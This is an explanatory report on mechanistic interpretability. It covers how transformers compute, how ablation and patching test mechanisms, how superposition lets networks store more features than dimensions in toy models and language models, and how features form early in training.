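# Mechanistic interpretability: how transformers learn features and algorithms from data

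## Transformers, training and what a mechanistic explanation is

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers identify what a trained network's internal signals represent and work out the steps that lead from input to output. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with behavioural evaluation, which examines only the network's inputs and outputs.

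Most of this work now concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other AI assistants. Engineers choose a transformer's architecture and training procedure, but nobody writes the rules it uses to predict text. It develops those rules during training, which starts with random numbers and adjusts them using a very large body of text. Researchers can therefore ask both how any mechanism inside a transformer works and what in the training data produced it.

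Mechanistic interpretability took its present form in research on image models. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues began the "Circuits" series in the online journal *Distill*. The series described vision networks as meaningful features connected by understandable algorithms. Olah then joined a group at the AI company Anthropic that applied the approach to language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared the task to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code. They began with the smallest transformers they could build, and much of the field still uses their description of the architecture.

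### One token through a transformer

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which had about 50,000 entries in the models of Elhage and colleagues. For example, "mind" is a likely next token after the text "Keep that in". This section follows the last token of that text, "in", through the model.

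The model first looks up "in" in a table called the embedding and retrieves a vector, a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each adds its output to the stream h:

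h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The formulas leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Every part only adds to the vector, so the final vector equals the embedding plus all the contributions. A researcher can study how one contribution affects the prediction.

Only attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head has two separable parts. The query-key part determines where the information comes from. The head computes a query vector from the stream at "in" and a key vector at "in" and every earlier position, then scores each position by how well its key matches the query. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one. Scores of 3 for "Keep", 1 for "that" and 0 for "in" would give weights of about 84%, 11% and 4%.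 The output-value part determines what the head copies. It multiplies the stream at each source position by a fixed matrix, and the head adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream at "in".

The MLP then works on each position separately. It projects the stream onto a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron and projects the result back. Barez and colleagues associate MLPs mainly with transforming features and recalling facts, and attention with routing information. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream at "in" into one score per vocabulary entry, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

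With this picture, Elhage and colleagues could read behaviour off the weights of one-layer models that had attention but no MLPs. In such a model, a single head can raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". But the query-key part depends only on "keep" and "in" (or "at"), and the output-value part only on "keep" and the predicted word. Because neither part depends on all three words, the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and they often saw such errors.

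In this small case, the two correct phrases come from the data, while the wrong ones presumably come from how the architecture splits the computation and not from anything in the text. A full account of a mechanism has to distinguish these two causes, and observing the behaviour alone would not have been enough to do so.

### Training, checkpoints and public model suites

Training adjusts the weights, meaning all the numbers in the matrices above, to make real text more probable. At each position the model pays a loss of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The training loss L is the average over many positions. Gradient descent computes how L would change with each weight and moves all the weights, θ, a small step downhill:

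θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Many training runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. A weight then stays large only if the gradient keeps pushing it away from zero, so weight decay favours solutions that reach a low loss with small weights.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient during training, and they attribute the difficulty of understanding training to the complexity of the interactions. In practice, researchers rely on checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at particular moments in training, to see when a structure appeared. If they also have the data in its original order, they can return to a checkpoint, change something and rerun the rest of training.

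Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, built a suite of models for this purpose. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size has two versions, one trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on the same collection with near-duplicates removed. Each model has 154 checkpoints, eleven from the first 512 steps and the rest at intervals of 1,000 steps. In one experiment, the team took four of the models back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training and repeated that last 7% with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. On WinoBias, which tests whether a model matches occupations with stereotyped pronouns, stereotyped answers became less frequent at every size, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model ended up giving anti-stereotyped answers more often than stereotyped ones. Since everything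 else stayed the same, the pronouns caused the difference, but a behavioural test cannot identify which internal mechanism they altered.

Pythia's models are weak by current standards. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much stronger open family, the latest in the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo series. Its models have 7 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in their main training stage, about twenty times Pythia's total. The institute released the data, the code and all the intermediate checkpoints, which companies seldom do for their own models. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, complained in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that even companies that give access to a model's internals rarely include checkpoints, and that a second training run of a large model is rarer still.

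### Features, circuits and algorithms

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that a feature's activation must predict the property's presence and that changing the activation must change related behaviour. Individual neurons make poor features because many respond to several unrelated properties. Researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a network packs more features into its activations than there are dimensions.

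A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. The algorithm is the procedure the circuit carries out, described without reference to particular weights, so two networks can carry out the same algorithm with different circuits. Olah gives a notation for simple cases in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). A copying head turns a feature X, "the token is X", into say(X), a feature that makes the model output X. A previous-token head turns X into prev(X), "the token before this one was X". Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, combine the two operations.

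Mechanisms also differ in whether the answer comes from the weights or the prompt. In-weights learning stores an association in the weights during training. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and the direct path from embedding to unembedding can store that pair without using the rest of the text. In-context learning improves the model's predictions using information in the prompt, without changing the weights.

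One of their examples of primitive in-context learning depends on how the name "Ralph" is tokenised. It is a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. At the token "R", some heads attend back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph". The prompt supplies the name, but the model learned the copying procedure in training and stores it in its weights, so in-context learning also has a training history.

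### What ablation and patching can prove

Observing that a head becomes active whenever "keep" occurs establishes only a correlation. Two interventions test for causal effects. Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average, to see what depends on it. Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another, to see what changes.

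Imagine a model that gives "mind" a probability of 88% after "Keep that in" and 27% after "Put that in". A head H is active in the first text and silent in the second. At least four different wirings would produce exactly these observations, and the interventions tell them apart:

| Role of H | "Keep that in", H ablated | "Put that in", H patched in from "Keep that in" |
|---|---|---|
| H alone raises "mind" | 27% | 88% |
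| H or a backup head raises "mind"; either is enough | 88% | 88% |
| H raises "mind" only together with a partner head | 27% | 27% |
| H is active, but no later component uses its output | 88% | 27% |

A drop under ablation means that H is necessary for the prediction, and a rise under patching means that H is sufficient to produce it in the other text. If H is merely correlated with the prediction, neither intervention has an effect. Ablation alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which a backup takes over when H is removed, so anyone who ran only the ablation would wrongly dismiss a head that contributes to the prediction.

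Both verdicts hold for these texts and for this network in its current state. Other pathways may contribute on other inputs, which is why Barez and colleagues warn that a causally tested mechanism can still be incomplete. Zeroing an activation may also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, in which case the damage may be poor evidence of what the component does. Saphra gave Quanta Magazine the example of a neuron whose removal makes a model bad at French. The neuron may handle French, or it may interact strongly with much of the network and the researcher just happened to test French.

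### Why the final checkpoint can mislead

Saphra's larger complaint is about explanations of why a structure exists. Her 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, compares the analysis of finished networks to biology before Darwin. An animal's traits can be leftovers, like the human tailbone, or side effects with no function, and an observer who ignores evolution will tend to invent a purpose for them. Networks also have a history, and they behave very differently early in training than they do later.

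Her main example comes from image classifiers, in which some neurons respond almost exclusively to one class, such as cats. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the loss that discouraged such selectivity, and test accuracy in one network rose by more than two percentage points. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity through the training of a larger image network, ResNet-50. In the early and intermediate layers, it rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images) and fell over the next few. Strongly suppressing selectivity from the start of training reduced accuracy for as long as the suppression continued, but the same suppression from the second epoch onward made almost no difference.

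These selective neurons can fairly be called vestigial in the finished network, but training went badly without them at the start. Ablating neurons in the final model could not have revealed this. The result covers only image networks, and in the last layers, which output the class, selective neurons stayed important throughout training.

The best evidence for language comes from Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), who trained versions of BERT, an older type of model that fills in masked words, in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. Some of BERT's heads specialise in linking words that are grammatically related. This attention pattern appeared abruptly, and the ability to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences improved sharply soon after. When the researchers penalised the pattern throughout training, the grammatical ability failed to develop. This is stronger evidence than an ablation,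 because it tests whether the network needs the structure in order to learn. It isn't conclusive, because the penalty steers attention away from grammatically related words, which a model may need for other reasons as well. Briefly suppressing the pattern at the very start of training improved the model for a while, which suggests that the pattern competes with other useful strategies.

In *Position* (2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues, including Saphra, turn the argument into a programme for the whole field. They note that most circuit studies examine a single model, and often a single checkpoint, so they cannot show whether a finding would hold if the model were trained from a different random initialisation.

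There are still good reasons to start with the finished model. It is what people use, and outsiders have no training checkpoints to study for most commercial systems. Many claims also don't require knowing how the model was trained. For example, the "keep … at mind" error follows from the weights, however they came about. In The Gradient, Saphra concedes this for simple claims about what a neuron responds to, and adds that causal claims require experiments whether or not anyone has observed the training.

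Training records can mislead too. The Pythia team found that a text's position in the training order had little effect on whether a model memorised it, but later studies with better methods found that models are more likely to memorise texts that come later in training. Researchers also have to know what to look for before they can trace a mechanism through the checkpoints. For example, they could measure when induction heads form only after Elhage and colleagues had identified them in small, fully trained models.

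## Superposition: how a network stores more features than it has dimensions

A language model's residual stream has at most tens of thousands of dimensions, but its training text mentions many more people, places and ideas than that. Superposition could explain how a network represents them anyway. In superposition, features have directions that overlap slightly, and a high-dimensional space has room for many more such directions than it has dimensions. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, the features that overlap with it appear slightly active too.

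Whether the benefit outweighs this drawback depends largely on the training data. Researchers know this mainly from very small networks trained on artificial data, because those are the only networks whose true features they know in advance.

### What counts as a feature

So far, this report has treated a feature as a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found it hard to define the term more exactly. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes any that a protein-folding network has learned but chemists haven't discovered. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. This definition works for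 curve detectors, which appear in many vision models, but it is hard to apply to a property that researchers have only seen mixed with others.

The causal definition that Barez and colleagues use allows any geometric structure in the activation space to be a feature. The simplest candidate is a neuron, which is one axis of the space, but if every feature were a neuron, there could be no more features than axes. A feature can also be a direction, which can point anywhere in the space. If a vector φ of length one represents that direction, the feature's strength in an activation h is the dot product φ·h.

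The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions. In the strong version every concept has one, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of them:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

In the weak version of the hypothesis, the network represents only some concepts as directions. Neither version implies that features are simple to compute. Detecting sarcasm may take many nonlinear steps, but the hypothesis concerns only how the network represents the result. Elhage and colleagues argue that directions are the natural format because a neuron in the next layer can read any direction in one step, while a nonlinear code would take several layers to decode. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version, because simple linear classifiers can read many concepts from activations and adding a single direction can change a model's behaviour in the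 expected way. They also list enough exceptions to treat the strong version as an approximation that sometimes fails.

The days of the week are a standard exception. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, suggest that a network may put them in a shared plane because it has to represent their order, such as Monday lying between Sunday and Tuesday. Seven unrelated directions would not encode this order. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring days would be about 51 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.62, and the most distant days would have a similarity of −0.90. Rotating by 51 degrees would turn each day into the next.

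Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a definition that covers both cases. They write an activation as

x = S₁f₁ + S₂f₂ + S₃f₃ + …

where the columns of the matrix Sᵢ span the subspace in which feature i lives, and the vector fᵢ gives its position there. On most inputs fᵢ is zero. A feature with one coordinate is an ordinary direction. If a feature has several coordinates and its values lie on a curve or a surface, it is a feature manifold.

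How many features a network has depends on how "feature" is defined. If a network represents the seven days of the week as points in a plane, they can be counted as seven features in two dimensions, which is superposition, or as one two-dimensional feature, which isn't. The definition also affects what researchers find. Michaud and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that can describe data only as sums of directions, on points from a circle. The autoencoders lowered their loss by covering the circle with up to dozens of directions, each active on a short arc.

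### Superposition, polysemantic neurons and distributed codes

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other, and some decoder must still be able to recover every feature with little error. Neither condition involves neurons, unlike two ideas that are easily confused with superposition.

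A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features in the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the directions are perpendicular, so the next layer can read each feature exactly, and there is no superposition. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons formed even though every feature could have had its own neuron.

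Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, where the idea of a polysemantic neuron barely applies. In an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so its individual axes have no special meaning. One could rotate the whole stream and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the model's output.

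Neuroscientists call a code distributed when many neurons help represent each item. Elhage and colleagues point out that the term covers two different things. For example, sixteen pictures might each show one of four shapes in one of four colours. Eight neurons, one for each shape and each colour, can represent all the pictures by splitting each into its shape and colour, without superposition. Four on-off neurons can also represent them by giving each picture its own binary pattern. This second code represents more items than it has neurons, but it works only if the network never needs to represent two pictures at once.

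### The toy model

To study superposition directly, Elhage and colleagues built a network whose features they knew because they had generated them. The input x is a list of n features. The network compresses it into m dimensions, fewer than n, and then reconstructs it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction of feature i, and the dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ determines how much of feature j leaks into the output for feature i. Training minimises the squared error of each feature, weighted by its importance Iᵢ. Each feature has a sparsity S, the probability that it is absent, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The experimenters could vary importance and sparsity and see how the directions changed.

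The smallest case has two features and one dimension. To simplify further, let each feature be either 0 or 1 and present with probability p, independently of the other. With W = (1, −1) and no bias, the features point in opposite directions along the single dimension:

| Input | Probability | h | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1 − p)² | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | p(1 − p) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
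| (0, 1) | p(1 − p) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | p² | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The network makes an error only when both features are present and cancel out, so its expected error is 2p². If it instead used the whole dimension for one feature and always output the average, p, for the other, its expected error would be the variance of the other feature, p(1 − p). Sharing the dimension is better when 2p² < p(1 − p), which happens when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.05, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.0475 without it, more than nine times as large. At p = 0.5, sharing doubles the expected error.

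The ReLU makes this possible. Without it, the input (1, 0) would produce (1, −1), and the expected error of sharing would be 2p, which is worse than neglect at every p. Elhage and colleagues note that the same is true of linear networks in general, which can do no better than keep the m most important components of the data.

The threshold depends on the features' relative importance and on how their strengths are distributed. If the second feature matters only a tenth as much as the first, neglecting it adds little to the loss, and sharing gives a lower loss only when p is below 1/12. With strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the actual experiments, the same comparison gives a threshold of 4/7, because a weak second feature cancels only part of the first.

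The same reasoning applies to larger networks. When features are rare, most inputs that contain any feature contain just one. On those inputs, the ReLU removes all negative interference, and a slightly negative bias can also remove small positive interference. The remaining errors come mainly from inputs with two or more active features. The frequency of such inputs falls with the square of p, the probability that a feature is active, while the loss from not representing a feature falls only in proportion to p.

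Elhage and colleagues trained networks to fit five features of different importance into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

### Phase diagram and geometry

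With two features and one dimension, the team varied how often the features occurred and the importance of the second, from a tenth to ten times that of the first. They trained ten networks at each setting and recorded whether the second feature was missing, shared the dimension or occupied it alone. The resulting map has three regions with sharp borders, like a phase diagram of ice, water and steam. Calculating the loss for each arrangement gave a similar map. The borders are sharp because the best solution switches from one distinct arrangement to another, so a small change in the data can cause a jump in the weights.

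Outside researchers replicated the basic results and found some complications. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a model without the bias, and found another solution in which both features point the same way and the network confuses them. This happens when both features are common and important. McGrath also found that one of the diagram's borders is gradual. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that the diagram looks quite different with other activation functions, so the outcome depends on the architecture as well as the data.

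With many equally important features, the network's directions form regular shapes. The team trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one. The sum, which includes feature i itself, measures how many features share its direction. For two opposite features of length one it is 1 + 1, so each gets half a dimension. As sparsity changed, the values clustered at a few fractions:

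| Shape | Features | Dimensions they share | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a twisted cube) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel one another would settle on a sphere. Larger networks combine small shapes in perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interferes with only a few others. Ivanov and colleagues later proved that when features use up all the available capacity, each one falls into a single subspace of this kind. Their theory also classifies all the shapes that Elhage and colleagues had found.

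These shapes depend on features being identical and independent, which real features aren't. Elhage and colleagues made one of five features in a pentagon rarer than the rest. The pentagon first bent to give it less space. Once the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and rearranged the remaining four into two opposite pairs. The researchers thought there was a good chance the geometry was partly peculiar to their toy model.

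A network can also usefully store only a limited number of features. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but that many features would be unreadable if several were often active together. Elhage and colleagues derived a limit from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If each of n features is active a fraction d of the time, the number of dimensions must be at least proportional to n·d·ln(1/d), so for a given sparsity, capacity grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. If the unknown constant is taken to be 1, the limit is about 22 features per dimension when each is active 1% of the time and about 145 when each is active 0.1% of the time.

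### How correlations in the data arrange the features

Features in text are far from independent. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, while "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" almost never do. In the two-feature case, suppose each feature still has frequency p, and both are present with probability q. Opposite directions produce an error only when both features are present, so their expected error is 2q. If the network instead gives both features the same direction, W = (1, 1)/√2, it reconstructs them perfectly when they occur together but outputs (½, ½) when only one is present, so its expected error is p − q.

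For rare features, opposite directions are therefore better when q is below p/3, meaning that one feature accompanies the other less than a third of the time. The same direction is better when q is above p/3. Two features can share a dimension without error if they never occur together and point in opposite directions, or if they always occur together and point the same way.

In larger toy networks, Elhage and colleagues found that features which occur together get perpendicular directions if there is room, since any interference between them would happen often. With less room they end up side by side, and with still less they merge. In one experiment, the team fitted three pairs of features into two dimensions, with the members of each pair always active together. When each pair was active less than about 5% of the time, the six directions formed a hexagon with partners next to each other.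 As the features became more common, the pairs merged one after another, and above about 25% all three had merged.

If correlations determine how features are arranged, separately trained networks should arrange them similarly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tests this directly. The researchers trained ten networks on each kind of data and compared the angles between the directions for different classes. With 30 classes in ten dimensions, the average agreement score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.26 when they were correlated in pairs and 0.88 when correlations linked all of them. Strong correlations in the data therefore mostly determined which features shared a dimension, whereas without correlations this was left to chance.

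Prieto and colleagues used the same toy network as Elhage and colleagues, but took the correlations between features from real text. Their features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing common function words. Each input lists which of these words occur in a passage.

Interference can help this network reconstruct its input. If "December" is present, "Christmas" is more likely to be present too, so a little leakage from one to the other improves the reconstruction on average. Related words therefore cluster, which wouldn't be expected if features only repelled each other. The clusters were distinct when the team compressed the words into 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but they returned at 800 when the team added weight decay.

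Weight decay has this effect because the two strategies need different amounts of weight. If the network keeps features apart and filters out the interference, each direction needs a length of about one, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. If the network instead uses correlations to describe all the words with m shared components, the squared weights add up to only m. For 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the second sum is about a tenth of the first.

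The months of the year formed a circle in this network, as they do in real language models. They also formed a circle when Prieto and colleagues applied principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, directly to the word data. The circle was therefore already present in the data, in the pattern of which months appear together.

This complicates the earlier account of the days of the week. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish incidental interference, in which unrelated features are packed together to save space, from structural interference, in which the arrangement represents a real relationship that the model needs. Prieto and colleagues' network never had to compute which month comes next, but the circle formed anyway. A circle in a language model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model calculates with it. A stronger test would be to move an activation around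 the circle and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

### Overlap and the benefit of wider models

Larger language models have lower loss, and the improvement follows a smooth curve called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition explains part of this curve. They used a variant of the same toy model with up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others, and controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. Ordinary weight decay made the network drop rare features, while a reversed version pushed all the feature vectors towards length one, so the network kept nearly all the features.

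When the network drops features, its loss is roughly the total frequency of the dropped features. How quickly the loss falls with width depends on how feature frequencies are distributed. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the width. With other distributions, the curve may not be a power law.

When the network keeps all its features, the loss comes from their overlaps. In a space of m dimensions, the squared overlaps between a direction of length one and any m perpendicular axes add up to one, so they average 1/m. Randomly chosen directions have the same average squared overlap, and no arrangement of very many directions can make it much lower. Because the error from interference grows with the square of the overlap, doubling the width should halve this part of the loss. In the toy model, the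 loss did fall approximately as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies, so the data affected the size of the loss but hardly the rate at which it fell. It fell faster only when a few features were far more common than the rest.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as the feature's direction. The squared overlaps between rows fell roughly as 1/m. After the team allowed for a constant loss that no increase in size removes, the remaining loss fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, where the theory predicts an exponent of 1. For DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling study, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

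The fit is good for such a simple theory, but it doesn't show that superposition is the cause. Random directions would also pass the overlap test, so the evidence rests mostly on the exponent. Wider models usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss must come from the processing in those layers, which their toy model leaves out. They also cite a competing theory that attributes the 1/m scaling to parts of the network doing the same job independently and averaging out their errors, though they think this applies mainly to networks with excess capacity. A better test would compare language models of the same size with different amounts of superposition. Liu and colleagues did this only in the toy model, where more superposition gave lower loss.

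### Computing with features in superposition

The toy model only stores features and reads them back, but a language model also has to compute with them. Superposition would be much less useful if the network first had to unpack each feature into its own neuron.

Elhage and colleagues tested this by training a network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. One feature needs two neurons for this, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network had 40 neurons and 100 features, each less important than the one before. When the features were always active, every neuron served a single feature. When features were active 1% of the time, some neurons served several. At 0.1%, all of them did, and the network approximated the absolute value of more features than it had neurons.

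In a related network, the team worked out part of the method. One neuron served two features, a and b, with very unequal weights:

neuron = ReLU(2a − ½b)

One neuron contributes half its value to the output for |a| and twice its value to the output for |b|. If b = −1 and a is absent, the neuron's value is ½, so |b| correctly receives 1 and |a| wrongly receives only ¼. If a = 1 and b is absent, the neuron's value is 2, so |a| correctly receives 1, but |b| wrongly receives 4. A second neuron cancels this large error by pushing the output for |b| far below zero when a is positive, and the final ReLU turns the result into zero. This correction can make the network miss b when both features are active, which rarely happens if both are rare.

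An experiment has to be designed carefully to show that a network computes in superposition. In an earlier version of their experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ReLU neurons just to reproduce its input. Where possible, the network shifted its neurons into the range where ReLU changes nothing, and so avoided the nonlinearity. Polysemantic neurons in such a network are evidence that it stores features in superposition, but little evidence that it computes with them. The absolute-value task forces the network to use the nonlinearity, because no linear network can solve it. But the task treats each feature separately, whereas language models constantly combine features, and the team left open which other functions a network can compute in superposition. They also could not use the loss to measure the gain from superposition, because making features rarer also changes the task.

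### Do large language models use superposition?

Elhage and colleagues argue that language models store information about many slightly famous people, probably more people than the models have neurons, and that each of these people appears in a tiny fraction of the text. The toy model uses superposition under these conditions. It also predicts that rarer features produce more polysemantic neurons. This matches observations of an image classifier in which such neurons become more common in later layers, where the features are more specific and so presumably rarer.

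Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) provided more direct evidence in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million directions, and about 12 million of them were active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 were active per token. Many of the directions had a clear meaning, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening or weakening them changed the model's output accordingly.

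Superposition would look like this, but the number of directions isn't a count of the model's features. The researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and the circle experiment showed that an autoencoder can split one feature into dozens. Barez and colleagues add that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, and conclude that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models.

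Individual neurons may be more informative than the superposition hypothesis led many researchers to assume. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the directions from sparse autoencoders, and they used the neurons to trace circuits. If this holds widely, researchers may often be able to skip the autoencoder. The finding is weaker evidence against superposition itself, because an MLP has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so features could be fairly separate in the MLP and still overlap in the stream.

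The strongest evidence for superposition comes from the model's output. A working model must be able to predict any token in a known vocabulary of tens of thousands, but the residual stream of most open models has only a few thousand dimensions. The tokens' directions must therefore overlap, and Liu and colleagues measured this overlap. It is harder to establish whether more abstract features also overlap, because nobody has a complete list of them. Elhage and colleagues suggested training a model without superposition to obtain such a list, even if the model performed worse.

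## How features form during training

Toy networks show which arrangement of features suits a particular kind of data, but not how or in what order a language model learns its features. Theory that starts from counts of which words occur together now explains the first steps of training fairly well. For the rest of training, researchers compare checkpoints using sparse autoencoders and related tools. These tools have flaws that can make a feature look newer or more important than it is.

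### Why simple statistics come first

Neural networks tend to learn simple statistics of their data before complex ones. Researchers call this the distributional simplicity bias. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) demonstrated it in image classifiers. Early in training, the networks relied on statistics such as the average value of each pixel and how pairs of pixels vary together. They used more complex relationships only later.

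Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, explain the bias with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by a series of corrections. If the input is a single number x with average μ, the expected loss is

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + L″(μ)·E[(x − μ)²]/2 + L‴(μ)·E[(x − μ)³]/6 + …

Each correction multiplies a derivative of the loss by a statistic of the data, first the variance and then a measure of skew, and divides the result by a number that grows quickly (2, 6, 24, 120). The early corrections therefore dominate at the start of training, when adapting to the simpler statistics reduces the loss most. The later corrections matter once training has made their derivatives large. Belrose and colleagues present this as an intuition, not a proof, and it assumes that no high-order derivative is unusually large at the start.

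For text, the simple statistics are n-gram frequencies, meaning how often single tokens, pairs and longer sequences occur. To see why, suppose one variable is 1 if a text's first token is "keep" and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 if its second token is "that" and 0 otherwise. Their product is 1 only for texts that begin "keep that", so its average is the frequency of that pair.

Belrose and colleagues tested the Pythia models on artificial text that matched real text only in its token or pair frequencies. The models' loss on this text fell early in training, then rose as the models came to rely on longer patterns that the artificial text lacked. The loss later fell even further, because the models had learned to pick up the text's statistics from the prompt. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024), Rende, Gerace and colleagues built copies of a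 text collection that preserved only interactions among a limited number of tokens. Their transformers stopped improving on the simple interactions while they were still learning the complex ones.

The effect is strong in ordinary language models. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that two Pythia models quickly matched the real frequencies of tokens and token pairs. As they did, their training loss approached the lowest value possible using only those frequencies.

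Biderman and colleagues object to the usual interpretation that networks favour simple patterns. Networks may instead favour frequent patterns, which happen to be simple in natural data. The two explanations are hard to separate in text, because a three-word sequence can never be more frequent than the two-word sequence it starts with. A good test would need artificial data in which some complex patterns are common and some simple ones are rare.

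### From word counts to associations

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) worked out how the earliest gradient steps change a transformer's weights. Their model has attention but no MLPs, and each vocabulary word has its own dimension in the residual stream.

Suppose that all the weights start at zero. The model then gives each of the V words in its vocabulary a probability of 1/V. At each position, a gradient step raises the score of the word that actually came next and slightly lowers the scores of all the others. Averaged over the whole text, the first step sets the output weight from word i to word j to

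W(i, j) = η · P(i) · [P(j | i) − 1/V]

Here η is the learning rate, P(i) is the fraction of the text that is word i, and P(j | i) is how often j comes directly after i. The weight is positive if j follows i more than 1/V of the time.

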